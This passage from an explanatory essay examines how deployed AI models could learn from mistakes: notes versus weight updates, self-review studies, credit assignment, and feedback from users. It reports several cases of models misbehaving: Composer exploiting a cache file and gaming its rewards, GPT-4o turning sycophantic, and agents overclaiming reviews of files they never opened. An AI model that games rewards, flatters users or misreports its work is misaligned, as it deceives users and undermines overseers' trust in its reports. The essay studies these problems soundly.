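Skeptics reply that notes preserve information, while learning also creates new concepts and skills. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at Go and chess by playing millions of games against itself and adjusting its weights. No set of notes would have given the untrained network that ability. Similarly, a fifteen-year-old can't become a leading surgeon by reading a surgeon's notebooks, and no prompt would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

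A more technical version of the argument is that a model with fixed weights can't imitate another program's continued learning. Suppose a developer trains a language model on the moves a second program makes as it learns a video game over a million weight updates, then freezes the language model's weights. The language model may be able to imitate the second program at any skill level in the data. But to keep improving as the second program would, it would have to work out how further updates would change that program's weights, using only its own temporary activity. In practice, the only way to find out the result of a million updates is to carry them out. Writing out its reasoning wouldn't help, because the language model would still be simulating one large learning process inside another.

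Supporters of notes can accept much of this and still think notes are enough for ordinary work. A model doesn't need a million updates to learn that a database stores amounts in cents. When there is little to learn, putting the information in the prompt can even work better than training. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, answered reversed questions about invented celebrities better when the facts were in its prompt than when it had been trained on them. The developer also updates the weights every few months by releasing a new model.

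Supporters who give that last reply concede part of the skeptics' point, since the new skills then come from training and not from notes. The next model also may not learn what earlier copies discovered at work, because a company's private notes may never enter the training data. The two sides disagree most about entirely new fields. Skeptics doubt that a frozen model could read a textbook on a science unlike anything in its training and then criticise and extend it, however large its context window. Supporters think an agent that keeps writing and using new textbooks is learning by any reasonable definition.

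The two sides also disagree about how suddenly AI could improve. Some people believe there is a continual-learning overhang, meaning that models already have so much knowledge and skill that a good way to update their weights during use would suddenly make them much more capable. Small research models can already change some of their weights as they read. However, the better notes become, the less such a breakthrough would add, and any overhang would then be largest in skills that models can learn through practice but not from notes. Nobody knows how good weight updates would have to be before they made a large difference.

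### Which mistakes notes can prevent

Notes are best suited to users' preferences and to facts that apply in only one setting, like the shop's price format. Both are easy to put into words and retrieve, and training them into weights that everyone shares would be wasteful or even harmful. A note can also correct a false date, but it doesn't help with dates that no one has corrected.

Notes also suit procedures whose steps the model can already carry out. A note to spell a word out before counting its letters would help a model that spells well but counts badly, and written instructions did help models with rare shift ciphers. A note to answer "I don't know" when unsure could reduce guessing, but only where the model can tell that it is unsure.

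Notes work less well for quick judgments that nobody can state as a rule, as in Patel's saxophone example. Stored examples may work better than rules for these judgments, as the plain records did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Patel's writing assistant improved once it had seen the paragraphs he rewrote, so saving those paragraphs for the next session might preserve more of his taste than any description of it.

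## How would a deployed model know that it had made a mistake?

The shop's coding agent learned its rule about cents because a user knew that the shop never sells $1,228,000 of goods in a month. If the total had come out as $45,000 when the correct figure was $40,000, the user would probably have believed it, and the agent would have had nothing to learn from. Notes and weight updates can both store a correction, but there first has to be evidence that the answer was wrong.

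### The available signals

| Signal | How reliable it is | Which mistakes it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and tools | Very, if the test measures the right thing | Those a program can check, such as faulty code or a wrong sum |
| Later outcomes | Fairly, but they come late and may have other causes | Those with visible results, such as a bad forecast or an edit that a programmer undoes |
| A user's correction | Often specific, but sometimes false or a matter of taste | Those a user notices and reports |
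| A user's rating | Less, because it gives no reason and may reward a pleasant tone | Those in answers that users rate |
| Another model's judgement | Uneven, and worse on harder cases | Potentially any |
| The model's own review | Uneven, and usually too favourable | Potentially any |

The signals that could cover every answer are the least reliable, and even tests can mislead. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer partly on software with a feature deleted by an agent. Composer has to write the feature again, and the software's tests decide the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. Code recovered this way would pass the tests, although the model had avoided some of the work it was supposed to practise.

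### Self-review in 2023

A model's own review would be the most convenient signal because it needs nobody else. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. The last column of the table shows the results when software used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

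| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without outside help, the models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers. Earlier studies, including *Reflexion*, had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues found that these depended on access to the correct answers. The GPT-4 results come from only 200 questions per test, so the small drops in accuracy could be due to chance, but two other models also got worse.

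The models could sometimes repair a wrong answer, but they also spoiled right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the balance:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*,

where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. If a model is right 95% of the time and repairs half of its errors, it gains 2.5 percentage points. It loses all of that if it spoils just 2.6% of its right answers. A model that is right half the time could spoil up to half of its right answers before it lost anything. Better models therefore have to be much more careful about changing their answers.

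Zhang tested 29 open models and found that review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On mathematics, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. It gained 7.3 points on causal inference, where it had made many more errors before review.

### Self-review in 2025 and 2026

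Later work suggests that models can correct many of their errors but don't notice them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models often correct an error in someone else's text but leave the same error alone in their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

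Adding "Wait" has an impressive effect, but the researchers already knew that the answers contained errors. A deployed system wouldn't have this information, so it would have to add "Wait" to right answers too, which could make some of them wrong.

Reasoning models now do some checking of their own work unprompted. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that 22% to 35% of their self-corrections begin without a visible error, when the model expresses doubt about an earlier step. Ordinary models rarely do this. The doubts are often unfounded, but they can reveal errors that the model would otherwise miss.

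Even a model that notices an error may fail to correct it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), inserting expressions of uncertainty helped four small models abandon wrong lines of reasoning, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when given the location of the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, possibly because the stronger model's errors were harder to fix.

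Correcting a step during a solution is different from judging finished work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked fresh copies of the same models how likely each solution was to work. These reviewers could read the software but couldn't see test results. The last two columns show how well the reviewers separated working solutions from failed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

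| Model | Solutions that worked | Average predicted chance | Ordinary review | Told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and ordinary review was barely better than chance at finding bad solutions. Telling reviewers to look for bugs made them less confident and may have helped Gemini and Claude tell good solutions from bad, but with 100 tasks the improvement was not statistically significant. Training on such verdicts would reward many broken solutions, which is why Greenblatt said self-verification has to be robust.

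Agents can rate their work too highly even when they have the results. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that called its work "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline was 3,395.

Reasoning models catch some errors as they work, so the 2023 finding no longer holds in its strongest form. But the newer models in these studies still can't reliably check whether their finished work is right.

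### Asking another model

A second model may have the same weaknesses as the first. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for predictions before any work had begun, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether a model could recognise a genuine correction. Models revised flawed answers with and without a user's feedback. In cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked which revision was better. When the errors had been inserted deliberately, it chose the fixed answer 81% of the time if the small model Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but only 55% if the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had.

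The figures for real conversations were 54% and 34%. These are less certain because a model also classified which revisions had fixed the problem, and its classifications agreed only weakly with human checks.

In another test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions. It chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time on problems that it could also fix without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on problems where it needed feedback. Another model's judgement is therefore still useful, but less accurate on the problems where outside help matters most.

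### Finding the step that went wrong

Even a reliable signal may indicate only that the whole task failed. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task. Each step has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result, so the agent succeeds about 37% of the time. Learning that an attempt failed raises the probability that any particular step was wrong from 0.5% to only 0.79%. A failed attempt contains about 1.6 wrong steps on average, so training that makes every step in it less likely also penalises about 198 correct steps.

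These mistaken penalties tend to cancel out over many attempts, because the right steps also appear in successful ones, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose a bad habit lowers the success rate from 37% to 36%. To distinguish this from chance with reasonable confidence, a developer would need about 18,500 attempts with the habit and as many without it. At four hours per attempt, one agent would need about 17 years, although many copies could share the work.

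People also find it hard to locate the faulty step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned a failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating 184 failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations. The best automatic method located the faulty step 14.2% of the time.

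Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report that Claude Opus 5 found the mistaken step in 51% of short records, which averaged nine steps, and 36% of longer ones, which averaged 29. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and 25%. The percentages suggest that there were only 28 longer records, so the scores on those are imprecise. Even the longer records are much shorter than a record of several hours of work would be. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, says that researchers have tested current methods on only 5 to 30 turns.

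Some methods give feedback on particular steps. When Cursor's Composer model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and carries on, so one bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and applies a form of self-distillation to that turn only, using the model with the hint as the teacher. This suits errors that software can locate, but a wrong assumption made in the first hour of a task may produce no error message.

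*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model diagnose its own attempts, then combines the diagnoses with the final results to assign credit to each step. In simulated household tasks, 95% of groups of attempts provided a learning signal, compared with 41% under GRPO, which gets no signal from a group whose attempts all have the same result. The quality of the extra signal depends on the diagnoses, which the researchers acknowledge may be unreliable.

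### Updating a model every five hours

Cursor also changes Composer's weights in response to real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Programmers use the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
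3. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant losses.

The last step guards against changes in behaviour since earlier tests. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes this danger of learning from users. The short cycle also means the model learns almost entirely from its own recent answers, rather than those of an older version.

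In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but the data come from real programmers' use rather than simulated tasks.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

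Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in real use, because users who need working code will complain. But complaints help only if the reward reflects them. Until Cursor changed the reward, it did not penalize the clarifying questions, however much they annoyed users.

Composer's updates come close to level CL3, where the weights change during use. However, the signal is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of interactions to improve the model. One programmer's correction has almost no effect on its own, and a rare mistake may have no measurable effect on the reward.

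### When ratings reward flattery

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter users, agree with them too readily, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It couldn't say how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

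The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the positive results. A user trial can't independently check ratings, because both measure what users like.

The same bias could make factual errors worse. A user who wrongly believes that Mill Bridge opened in 1931 may give a thumbs-up to an answer that repeats that date and a thumbs-down to one that corrects it.

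### Mistakes that users don't notice

Users can often spot faulty code because the program doesn't run. They are much worse at spotting hallucinations, such as a false birthday for a stranger, because they usually don't know the right answer.

Unnoticed errors can reverse the incentive to abstain. Suppose a developer gives a model +1 when the user accepts an answer, −1 when the user objects and 0 when the model says "I don't know". If the model is right with probability *p*, and users notice a share *d* of its errors but never object to right answers, the expected reward for answering is

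1 − 2(1 − *p*)*d*.

For a guessed birthday, *p* is 1/365. If users notice 5% of the false dates, guessing gets an average reward of 0.90, although nearly every answer is wrong. Abstaining gets a higher average reward only when users notice more than about half of the errors. Wei and colleagues were able to use rewards to train models to abstain because they already had the right answers.

Training on users' objections also teaches the model to avoid the falsehoods that people catch, such as a claim that a bridge opened in 1037, but leaves the ones that sound right. Complaints could therefore fall much faster than errors.

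Agents create a similar problem when users see only a final report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line unique to a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A user who trusted the report would have no reason to complain, but software could find this kind of error by comparing the report with the record of opened files.

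### Corrections that are false or personal

When users do object, their feedback can help a lot. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests on real conversations, it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

These results are about revising one answer, and training a model on feedback is harder. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that such training improved scores on one test but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that studies underestimate the value of feedback because language models used as judges often prefer the uncorrected answer. That may partly explain the mixed results, but they didn't train a model on the feedback in their own experiments.

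Much feedback also shouldn't change a model that everyone shares. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to every user who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong, and the preference belongs in that user's notes.

Other corrections are false, and models may accept them. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models became less accurate when users challenged their answers. If a model accepts a false correction and its developer then trains it on the conversation, the model can learn the falsehood. A developer could check corrections against a reliable source or wait until several users report the same error. But only one user may ever correct the opening date of an obscure bridge, and the date may not be online.

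To find mistakes that nobody reports, a developer could check a random sample of answers against sources. If 5% of answers contained a mistake, collecting 10,000 mistakes would take about 200,000 checks. In the earlier example with frequencies proportional to 1/*i*, fixing every kind of mistake in that collection would still leave 47% of the original mistakes.
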